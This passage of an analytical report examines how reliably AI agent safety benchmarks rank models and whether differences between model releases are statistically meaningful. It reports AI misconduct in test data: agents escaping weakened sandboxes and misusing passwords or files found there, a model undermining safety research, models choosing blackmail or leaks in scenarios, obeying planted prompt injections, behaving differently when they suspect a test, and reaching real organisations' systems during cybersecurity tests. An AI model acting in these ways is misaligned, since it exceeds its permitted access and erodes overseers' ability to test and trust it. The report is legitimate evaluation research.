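| Mistral-Large | 0.50 (14th) | 0.81 (9th) | 0.24 (tied last) |

Llama-3.1-8B is the safest model on AgentHarm and close to the worst on the other two benchmarks. Its first place may partly reflect weak tool use, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. On InjecAgent, it produced valid output in only 116 of 300 cases, and the table leaves out invalid outputs. Counting them as safe for every model would raise Llama-3.1-8B's score from 32% to 74% and move it from 17th to 13th.

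Wang and colleagues compare the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was +0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, +0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm.

Task-sampling error is far too small to explain this disagreement. When Wang and colleagues redrew each benchmark's tasks at random, the new rankings correlated with the original ones at 0.97 or higher on average. If two benchmarks this precise measured the same thing, their rankings would correlate at well over 0.9.

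However, each model ran only once on each benchmark, so the study did not measure run-to-run variation directly. Resampling the tasks accounts for chance variation that affects each task separately, but not for changes that affect a whole run, such as a provider changing the model behind an endpoint.

### Why seven models are too few

Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between R-Judge and AgentHarm results across 18 models. Their first comparison, on seven models, gave a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off in which models that refuse harmful tasks also raise more false alarms.

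If two rankings of *n* models are unrelated, their rank correlation has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. With seven models, unrelated rankings correlate at 0.5 or more in either direction about 27% of the time, and at 0.64 or more about 14% of the time. With 18 models, a correlation of 0.5 or more occurs less than 4% of the time. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that a quarter of random seven-model subsets of their 18 models had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

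With only eighteen models, the 95% interval around the correlation of +0.02 runs from about −0.45 to +0.48, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. The models are also not independent, since they come from only eight developers. Leaving out one developer at a time gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39.

A correlation can be misleading because of which models were tested, as well as how many. Among the first nine models, the share of harmless traces cleared on R-Judge correlated at 0.85 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Among 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. If the two measures were unrelated, a correlation as high as 0.85 would appear by chance in less than 1% of samples of nine models, so the first nine were probably unusual in some way.

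A correlation found in 21 models may not hold for newer ones. Among the original 21, models that did better on knowledge tests were more likely to choose blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, and the correlation between knowledge and safety was −0.44. Among 19 further models, it was +0.07. The change could be due to chance, because the interval for the difference between the original 21 models and all 40 includes zero.

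### Twelve newer models on four benchmarks

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested 12 more recent models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench. ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break ethical or legal rules to meet performance targets. They measured how closely the four benchmarks' model rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which is 1 if the rankings are identical. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), and they conclude that the rankings agree no better than random ones.

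This figure is weak evidence. Ten of the 11 models tied at zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark barely ranks them. AgentHarm used 50 tasks per model, and most of the gaps between models are within noise. For example, GPT-5.4's rate of 4% has a 95% interval of 1% to 13%, which overlaps with the interval of 8% to 29% for Qwen 3.5 35B's rate of 16%. Recomputing W from the published scores, with tied models sharing an average rank, gives 0.19 instead of 0.10. That is still no sign of agreement, since W averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings.

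A more serious doubt is that the AgentDojo scores may be reversed. Li and colleagues calculate the attack success rate as one minus a "security" score, which would be wrong if that score already counts successful attacks. By their calculation, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed the attacker every time on AgentDojo, yet none of the three obeyed any of the 50 injected instructions on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues explain the AgentDojo result by saying that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones, but this doesn't explain the InjecAgent result. Reversing the AgentDojo scores raises W to 0.56 (p ≈ 0.01), which would mean that the benchmarks agree to a fair degree. Much of that agreement would come from Grok 4.20, which would then be the least safe of the 11 models on all four benchmarks.

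One reversal in the data doesn't depend on AgentDojo.

| Model | InjecAgent attacks that succeeded | Rule-breaking on ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42% (29–56%) | 16% (10–26%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% (0–7%) | 45% (35–56%) |

Whether Gemini or Llama 4 is safer depends on the risk. Gemini is much safer against planted instructions, but Llama 4 is much less likely to break rules under pressure to perform. Both gaps are more than four standard errors, so more runs would be unlikely to reverse either one.

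### Renaming the attacker's tool

A score can also change when only the description of the threat changes. In Agent Security Bench (ASB), the attacker offers the agent a harmful tool, in one case named DNSPoisoning. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave such tools harmless-sounding names, such as DNSConfiguration, without changing the attacker's goal, the task or the scoring rule.

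Karamchandani and colleagues made the opposite change on two other benchmarks, replacing ordinary tool names with threatening ones. MCPTox hides a malicious instruction in the description of a tool with a neutral name, and AgentDojo's attacks are meant to make the agent misuse an ordinary tool. The experiments took 28,904 runs in total.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success rate | Change, with 95% interval | Standard errors |
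|---|---|---|---|
| ASB, GPT-5-mini | 36.7% → 48.3% | +11.7 (4.4 to 19.1) | 3.1 |
| ASB, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9% → 34.1% | +13.2 (6.3 to 21.1) | 3.5 |
| MCPTox, GPT-5-mini | 32.0% → 21.0% | −11.0 (−15.6 to −6.6) | 4.8 |
| MCPTox, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0% → 4.9% | −4.1 (−7.6 to −1.0) | 2.5 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 22.7% → 22.2% | −0.5 (−3.7 to 2.5) | 0.3 |

The intervals are wide despite the large number of runs because results that share a renamed tool or test case are not independent. Each version of ASB has 540 planned runs per model but only 36 attacker tools, so Karamchandani and colleagues resampled whole tools instead of single runs.

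Two of the renamed versions in the MCPTox experiment turned out to be identical, which provides a direct check on noise. GPT-5-mini's attack success rate differed by 2.1 points between them, while the effect of threatening names was about five times as large, at 11 points.

Agents' tendency to avoid tools that sound dangerous explains only part of the effect. Threatening names on MCPTox were also longer than the originals, which included "qubit" and "fish". When Karamchandani and colleagues used harmless names that matched the threatening ones in length and format, GPT-5-mini's attack success rate still fell by 8.5 points. A benchmark designer could therefore shift the score unintentionally even after removing every alarming word.

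The renamed ASB attack may not be equivalent to the original. A tool called DNSConfiguration sounds legitimate, so the agent may be judging a different request. But an attacker can choose a harmless-sounding name, and in that case the original benchmark understates the danger by 12 to 13 points.

The study did not test whether rankings reverse, but its results show no reversal. GPT-5-mini was easier to attack than Claude Haiku 4.5 on both ASB and MCPTox, before and after the renaming. Comparing scores from different versions of a benchmark can be misleading, however. On ASB, GPT-5-mini's attack success rate is 16 points higher than Haiku's when both are tested with the original names, but less than 3 points higher when GPT-5-mini is tested with the original names and Haiku with the harmless ones.

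### Changes that affect some models more than others

A change reverses the ranking of two models only if it shifts one model's score relative to the other's by at least the original gap between them. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports such a case from tests of six models on four safety benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. The change was a scaffold called map-reduce, which splits each question among several worker calls to the model and then combines their answers. Its effect on the share of safe answers varied widely between models.

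| Model | No scaffold | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 55.1% |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | 67.9% |

DeepSeek leads Llama 4 by 3.2 points without the scaffold and trails it by 12.8 points with it. Each model answered roughly 2,500 questions in each setting, so these gaps are about 2.4 and 9 standard errors. The scaffold usually dropped the answer options before passing questions to the workers, which changed the test, so it may not have made DeepSeek more dangerous. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching the same safety questions from multiple-choice to open-ended raised scores by about 5 to 20 points. The two formats used different graders, so this increase combines the effects of format and grading.

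A reported reversal in rankings can be noise. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, a 2026 study of agents that operate phones, compared a strict prompt with a minimal one on about 200 cases per model. GPT-5.5 ranked fourth of five models under the strict prompt and first under the minimal one. But it trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro by 9.2 points (1.9 standard errors) under the strict prompt and led it by 1.5 points (0.3 standard errors) under the minimal one. The correct answers also changed with the prompt. Kimi 2.5 came last under both prompts.

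Rewording the judge's instructions can change safety scores even when the models' answers stay the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave one judge 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had it grade six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The 95% interval for this 24.2-point spread is 20.4 to 28.7 points, so the choice of requests can't explain it. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points.

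The models' order changed much less than their scores. Kendall's tau averaged 0.89 across pairs of versions, so about one in 18 pairs of models swapped places between two versions. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 versions, while models with similar rates, such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often swapped places. Zhang had no human labels to check which version was most accurate.

Changing the judge matters less in some tests. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how models recognise and respond to physical risks, rescored five models' answers with two other judges, keeping the reference answers and grading criteria fixed. No score moved by more than 1.5 points, and only three models, all within 1.9 points of one another, changed order.

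### Should safety benchmarks agree?

As Wang and colleagues point out, benchmarks of different behaviours should be expected to disagree. Recognising danger in another agent's trace, ignoring a planted instruction and refusing a harmful request are separate skills, and a model can have one without the others. A low correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm means that neither score can substitute for the other, not that either benchmark is defective.

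Model rankings can differ even between benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 chat-model benchmarks and compared rankings on the 48 with usable results. Benchmarks that shared a safety label, such as "refusal" or "bias", often had weak or even negative correlations. In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement doesn't prove the benchmarks are badly made, because a label like "bias" may cover several real behaviours. But the label alone doesn't show which behaviour a score describes.

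Some benchmarks of the same behaviour agree. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of +0.72 with scores on a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks. The size of the relationship is uncertain, because resampling the developers gives an interval of +0.17 to +0.97. That interval can include zero if the two models with no AgentHarm score would both have scored as very safe.

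Researchers can therefore still make the narrow claim that model A obeyed fewer planted instructions than model B with a stated scaffold, wording, judge and number of tries. The claim is stronger if A also obeys fewer under several wordings and on another benchmark of planted instructions.

The claim that one model is safer than another overall is easiest to defend when it does better on every relevant benchmark. Among the 153 possible pairs of Wang and colleagues' 18 models, 46 (30%) have one model that did better on all three measures in the first table. If the three rankings were unrelated, about 25% of pairs would. o3-mini beat nine of the other 17 models on all three measures, though some of its leads are too small to distinguish from noise. For the other 107 pairs, which model is safer depends on which behaviour matters most for the intended use.

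## How many release-to-release safety differences survive

System cards often compare a new model's safety with that of the version it replaces. These comparisons should be easier to trust than rankings of rival models, because one team tests both versions and can keep the tasks, scaffold and judge the same. But readers can check a comparison only if the developer also reports how many attempts it used.

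### What a difference has to survive

A release-to-release difference survives if it meets four conditions:

- Both versions took the same test with the same setup, including the system prompt, the safeguards and the number of tries.
- The number of attempts and the failure rate are public for both versions.
- The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero after allowing for run-to-run variation and for groups of related tasks.
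- The interval still excludes zero after a correction for the number of comparisons made.

A difference that meets the first two conditions but fails either of the others does not survive, though it may still be real. If the setup or the counts are unknown, nobody outside the company can assess the difference.

Few developers publish intervals that allow for related tasks. A reader can get around this by working out how many independent attempts per model the difference would need to be significant:

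n = z² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

This is the earlier sample-size formula for two failure rates, p₁ and p₂, without the allowance for 80% power. Here z is 1.96 for a single comparison, or 2.94 after a Bonferroni correction for 15 comparisons. If a test has 1,700 attempts and the formula requires 100 independent ones, the difference survives unless the tasks are so closely related that the 1,700 attempts carry less information than 100 independent ones. With one attempt per task, the formula already includes ordinary run-to-run variation.

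### What developers publish

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine companies that offer their own models through an API, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

| Practice | Companies out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Give models dated or numbered names | 9 |
| Publish safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Publish safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
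| Document names that always refer to one fixed version | 5 |
| List which version each general name currently points to | 2 |
| Let outsiders match a model's response to the safety tests of that exact version | 0 |

Six companies compare versions, so at most six could meet the four conditions. The number may be lower, because the study did not check whether the comparisons came with counts or intervals.

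The zero in the last row makes reruns hard to interpret. DeepSeek has replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times since May 2024. A company can also change the system prompt or the safety filters without changing the model. If an outsider reruns a safety test and gets a different rate, the published figure may have been due to chance or the system may have changed. Abraham and Bucknall add that six of the nine companies have terms of service that may discourage outside testing.

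Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections, changing "Mythos" to "Fable". The two products share a model, but Fable has stricter safeguards, so the label can affect what a result means.

System card summaries often describe differences in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 opens with a summary that compares the model with Opus 5 in eight areas of safeguards and harmlessness. The new model gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single requests. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. Results on child safety and mental health were comparable, and the model was slightly more even-handed about politics. Its election results were slightly lower "but within the margin of error".

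Only the elections comparison mentions a margin of error. If nothing had changed between the two models, eight independent tests at the 5% level would have a 34% chance of producing at least one significant difference. The three topics from longer conversations are even harder to judge, because the summary doesn't give the number of topics tested. If there were twenty, the results for a few would probably have changed noticeably by chance.

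*Silent Updates* cites STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting tests of what frontier models can do. A similar standard for safety comparisons could be short. Reports would have to state the number of attempts and failures for each version, the number of runs, how related tasks are grouped, and the total number of comparisons.

### One sandbox test with a huge gap and a tiny one

Developers often run agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off workspace meant to keep them away from files and systems they don't need. In November 2026, Anthropic reported how often its models used material from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rates as 39% for Mythos 5, 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, in a test of "more than 1,800 scenarios".

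The next table assumes exactly 1,800 independent scenarios, each run once per model.

| Comparison | Gap | 95% interval | Independent scenarios needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 | 35.9 points | 33.5 to 38.3 | 8 |
| Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | 0.2 points | −0.9 to 1.3 | about 59,500 |

To have an 80% chance of detecting gaps of these sizes, a test would need 17 scenarios per model for the large gap and about 121,600 for the small one.

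The scenario count comes from a short news report, but these conclusions hardly depend on its exact value. With only 180 scenarios, the drop from 39% to 3.1% would still be about nine standard errors, and with 18,000, the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% would still be only about one.

Pairing the results by scenario would not make the small gap statistically significant either. Out of 1,800 scenarios, 3.1% is about 56 failures and 3.3% is about 59. The case most favourable to a real difference is that Opus 5.5 failed every scenario that Mythos 5.2 failed, plus a few more. Allowing for rounding in the percentages, the two models would then differ on at most five scenarios. If the models were equally safe, the same model would fail all five about 6% of the time.

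The drop from 39% to 3.1% would also remain statistically significant if outcomes were extremely clustered. If the 1,800 scenarios came from 26 sandboxes, and every scenario in a sandbox always had the same outcome, each model would have only 26 independent observations, with roughly ten failures against one. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.005 for that difference.

However, neither gap is a release-to-release difference. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that Mythos 5.2 replaced Mythos 5.1, so the drop from 39% covers two releases. Opus 5.5 belongs to a different product line. The figures show that Mythos became much less likely to use outside material over two updates, but not when the change happened.

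### Two releases on the same scenarios

A second sandbox test, Siren, has results for all three versions of Mythos. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes the test, which gives an agent a routine task in a weakened sandbox and leaves something useful, such as a password or a file, just outside. According to Faisal, Siren has more than 1,700 fixed scenarios across 26 sandboxes, and six models were tested on all of them without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

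*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, says the test distinguishes between trying to reach outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without any reasonable justification. Anthropic calls the most serious of these misaligned use. The rate of misaligned use was 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models.

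The table uses the least favourable figure for Mythos 5.2, 1.6%, and again assumes one run per scenario. The last column corrects for 15 comparisons, the number of pairs among six models.

| Release | Drop in misaligned use | 95% interval | Independent scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 to 5.1 | 13.1 points | 10.5 to 15.7 | 152 |
| Mythos 5.1 to 5.2 | 11.1 points | 9.4 to 12.8 | 89 |

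Both drops are much larger than noise would explain if the scenarios are independent, but scenarios from the same sandbox may not be, and each sandbox supplies about 65. By the design-effect formula, 1,700 scenarios would be equivalent to fewer than 152 independent ones if results from the same sandbox had a correlation above 0.16, and to fewer than 89 if it were above 0.28. Qiu's typical correlation between bugs from the same software project was 0.034, well below both values. Results on maths problems made from a common template were much more correlated, and Siren's scenarios are also built from a limited set of parts.

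Some of this correlation should cancel when models are compared, because every model faced the same sandboxes. Mythos 5.2 rarely misused anything, so the second drop would be in doubt mainly if Mythos 5.1's misuse came almost entirely from three or four sandboxes. Results for each sandbox would settle whether the drops hold up. Until then, it is reasonable to count both as surviving, with more confidence in the second.

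The test setup can change Siren's results as much as a new release does. Faisal reports that models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when the system prompt named the type of sandbox and listed six rules about its boundaries. Adding a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on the agent's actions to these rules reduced misaligned use to zero in five of the six models. Mythos 5's rate, the highest of the six without these measures, fell from 25.8% to 0.1%, according to 杨. If a developer tested an old model without the rules and a new one with them, two equally safe models could appear 20 points apart.

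Smaller wording changes matter too. Removing text that gave the agent broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate of reaching outside by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about the cost of failure changed the rate by at most 6 points. A comparison between two system cards is therefore unreliable if the developer revised the scenarios in between, even if the test kept its name.

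The newest models still reached out of the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios, so a lower rate of misuse doesn't mean that they stay inside it. The results support only the narrower claim that Mythos 5.1 and then Mythos 5.2 were less likely to misuse what they found.

### A model that suspects a test

A new model may behave better partly because it recognises the test, and testing it on more scenarios can't rule this out. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a measure from the Mythos 5.2 system card. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where it treated a situation as a test and this affected a real choice.

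| Model | Share of audit records |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The rise from Mythos 5.1 to 5.2 would be statistically significant with about 284 independent records per model, and the rise from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would be with about 1,080.

cheema objects that the card hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A rough calculation suggests how much could be at stake. Suppose awareness affected 43% of the scenarios in the sandbox test as well, and Mythos 5.2 behaved well in all of those. If the remaining scenarios were typical, its failure rate without awareness would be 3.1/0.57, or 5.4%, still far below Mythos 5's 39%.

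But the remaining scenarios may not be typical. The model might be most suspicious when the temptation is most obvious, which is also when it would otherwise be most likely to fail. In the extreme case, it would have failed every scenario that made it suspicious, and its failure rate would be 46%. This is very unlikely, and Mythos 5 may also have recognised some tests. Finding where the true figure lies in this range would require an experiment that changes how test-like the scenarios seem.

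### A sevenfold rise without counts

Safety can also get worse between releases. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* highlights a test by the UK government's AI safety institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research, that is, to work against attempts to test and evaluate its behaviour.

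Simula's article doesn't give the counts behind the ratio, and a ratio alone can't show whether a difference is within noise. Suppose both models made the same number of attempts. If a sevenfold rise was from one failure to seven, equally safe models would produce a split at least that uneven 7% of the time. If it was from two failures to fourteen, they would do so only 0.4% of the time, but the 95% interval for the ratio would still run from 1.6 to about 63.

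The number of attempts needed depends on how common the behaviour was before.

| Older model | Newer model | Attempts per model for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 24 |
| 1% | 7% | 164 |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | about 1,730 |

A test of a few hundred attempts would probably detect the sevenfold rise if the older model failed 1% of the time, but not if it failed 0.1% of the time. The older model's rate also affects how much the rise matters in practice. A model that sabotages 35% of safety research is useless for that work, while one that sabotages 0.7% might be usable with close supervision.

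Because the counts are missing, outsiders can't tell whether the sevenfold rise is real or noise. A fairly small test could confirm a rise that large.

Simula also reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injections and that the model handled self-harm risks less well. It criticises the card for placing these results beneath a reassuring headline. It adds that outsiders can't reproduce many of the strongest benchmark results because those results rely on internal tools or settings that the public API doesn't offer. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and comparable declines in safety in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

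### Changes that cancel out in the average

Two versions of a model can have the same failure rate but fail on different tasks. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) measured this on a test of knowledge rather than safety, asking two versions of Qwen 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. The average score rose from 44.9% to 47.7%, equivalent to 56 more questions answered correctly.

That gain was the net result of much larger changes in both directions. The newer version did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254, with no reliable change on the other 1,440. It improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law.

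Cacioli identified reliable changes using an index from clinical psychology. It divides the change on each question by a standard error and counts the change as reliable if the result exceeds 1.96. The study uses the same standard error for every question, which is too small for questions of middling difficulty. If both versions had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the method would report a change about half the time. These false positives can't explain most of the Qwen result, because the typical reliable change was 90 percentage points, meaning that one version nearly always answered the question correctly and the other nearly always got it wrong.

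The study's shuffling check tests whether gains outnumber losses, so it can't show that the losses were noise. In 95% of the shuffles, at most 299 questions got worse, and the study observed 254. But the shuffles appear to swap the old and new versions at random for each question, which can reverse the direction of a change but doesn't alter its size. Tossing a coin for each of the 560 changed questions gives almost exactly the same 95% limit.

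The study's other pair, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, shows a similar pattern, but the paper's counts conflict. One set of figures implies that 591 questions changed, and another implies 426. For this pair, the paper also compares the repeated answers with a single answer per question at temperature 0. The single answers missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes, and 83 of the 329 changes they showed were not reliable. An evaluation with one run per task would therefore give a poor list of what an update fixed or broke.

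These effects may be larger or smaller in safety tests and in larger models, but the same thing could lie behind the 3.1% and 3.3% in the sandbox test. The 56 scenarios that Mythos 5.2 failed could be almost the same ones that Opus 5.5 failed, or entirely different ones. If they are different, a company that had tested its own workflow with Opus 5.5 and fixed the weak points would face new ones after switching, even though the two models' scores are nearly equal. Developers could show how much the failures overlap by reporting how many tasks only the old version failed and how many only the new one did. Those two numbers are also enough to run McNemar's test.

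### The count

No one appears to have published a count of how many safety differences between releases hold up. As a start, the table covers seven comparisons of agent behavior, taken from summaries of Anthropic's system cards and from reports on its tests. It leaves out the drop from 39% to 3.1%, which spans two releases, and any comparisons between product lines.

| New model | Reported change from earlier versions | Attempts per model | Verdict |
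|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | Misaligned use in Siren: 25.8% → 12.7% | over 1,700 | Survives |
| Mythos 5.2 | Misaligned use in Siren: 12.7% → at most 1.6% | over 1,700 | Survives |
| Mythos 5 | Compromises safety research about seven times as often | Not given | Cannot be assessed |
| Mythos 5 | Blocks prompt injections less well | Not given | Cannot be assessed |
| Opus 5.5 | Resists prompt injections as well or better | Not given | Cannot be assessed |
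| Opus 5.5 | Follows malicious instructions more often in some circumstances | Not given | Cannot be assessed |
| Opus 5.5 | More capable of running a covert influence campaign, in a variant with less safety training | Not given | Cannot be assessed |

Two of the seven differences (29%) survive. None of the other five clearly fails, but these summaries don't include their counts. If the full tables in the cards supplied those counts and supported every claim, all seven would survive, so the share could be anywhere from 29% to 100%.

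This sample is small and not random, partly because summaries tend to include the changes that developers or reviewers found most striking. The two differences that survive are both very large and come from one test of one product line. The sample includes no comparisons from OpenAI or Google, so it gives no survival rate for either company.

Reporting on capability tests can be more exact than reporting on safety tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Those figures are enough to calculate that the gap is about seven standard errors. Opus 5.5's card uses the phrase "similarly or better" for prompt injection, which doesn't give readers enough information to do the same calculation.

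Claims that safety has not changed also need numbers. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. Both could be true if the old filters blocked many harmless requests, but showing that the safeguards are equally robust would require a large test. Even if exactly 5% of test attacks succeeded against each version, it would take about 3,650 independent attacks on each to show that the true success rates are within 1 percentage point of each other.

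The closest published figure to a survival rate comes from *Mind the GAP*, a study of how system prompts affect agents' tool use. Of 16 significant differences between prompt conditions, 13 (81%) held up with only one run each. This rate is not a good guide to differences between releases. Researchers choose prompt conditions they expect to change behaviour, and the 16 effects had already passed a significance test, while many differences between releases are much smaller. A new release can also change the model, its safeguards and its recommended settings together, whereas changing only the prompt leaves the model the same.

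A safety difference that holds up between releases doesn't show which change in training caused it. 杨 reports that Anthropic suspects its newer models did better on Siren because of new training data and training environments with stricter boundaries, but has not fully established the cause. Each release is also a single trained model, and training it again could give a somewhat different result.

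### Acting before a difference is significant

Waiting for statistical significance can be dangerous, so a developer that sees signs of a serious loss of safety may have good reason to act before it can rule out chance, particularly if the harm would be hard to undo.

The seven-against-one example supports this view. With p = 0.07, the rise misses the conventional significance threshold. But if every failure rate seemed equally likely before the test, the probability that the new model is worse would be about 98%, so ignoring the result would be a mistake.

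A significance test may be impossible in practice for very rare and serious failures. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, says that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. This happened in six of 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500. Showing that a new model had halved this rate would take about 1.1 million runs of each version.

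Anthropic acted without waiting for such a comparison. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused internal ones, while it added more layers of protection. Three incidents had shown that the existing protection could fail, regardless of which model was slightly more likely to get past it.

Developers already rely on judgement for many release decisions. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's assessments of whether a model has reached a new level of risk are "a function of vibes" informed by a lot of data, although he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

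If a developer tracks 20 kinds of harm and nothing has changed, about ten will look worse in the new version by chance. Acting early on all ten as if they were real losses of safety would waste effort, and training the model to refuse more often in those areas could make it less useful there. A category that scores badly by chance will also usually score better on the next test, so a fix that does nothing will seem to have worked.

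How much evidence a developer needs should therefore depend on what it plans to do. Rerunning a suspicious category on several hundred new cases takes little work and can't hurt users, so a small apparent decline is reason enough to do it. Delaying a release is more disruptive, but even weak evidence of a severe harm may justify it. Retraining the model to fix a specific weakness makes sense only once a second test has confirmed the weakness.

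By the same reasoning, a developer with weak evidence has less excuse for announcing that a model has become safer than for suspecting that it has become less safe. A mistaken suspicion usually leads to extra testing or delay, but a mistaken announcement may lead customers to give their agents access to more email accounts, files and passwords than they otherwise would.
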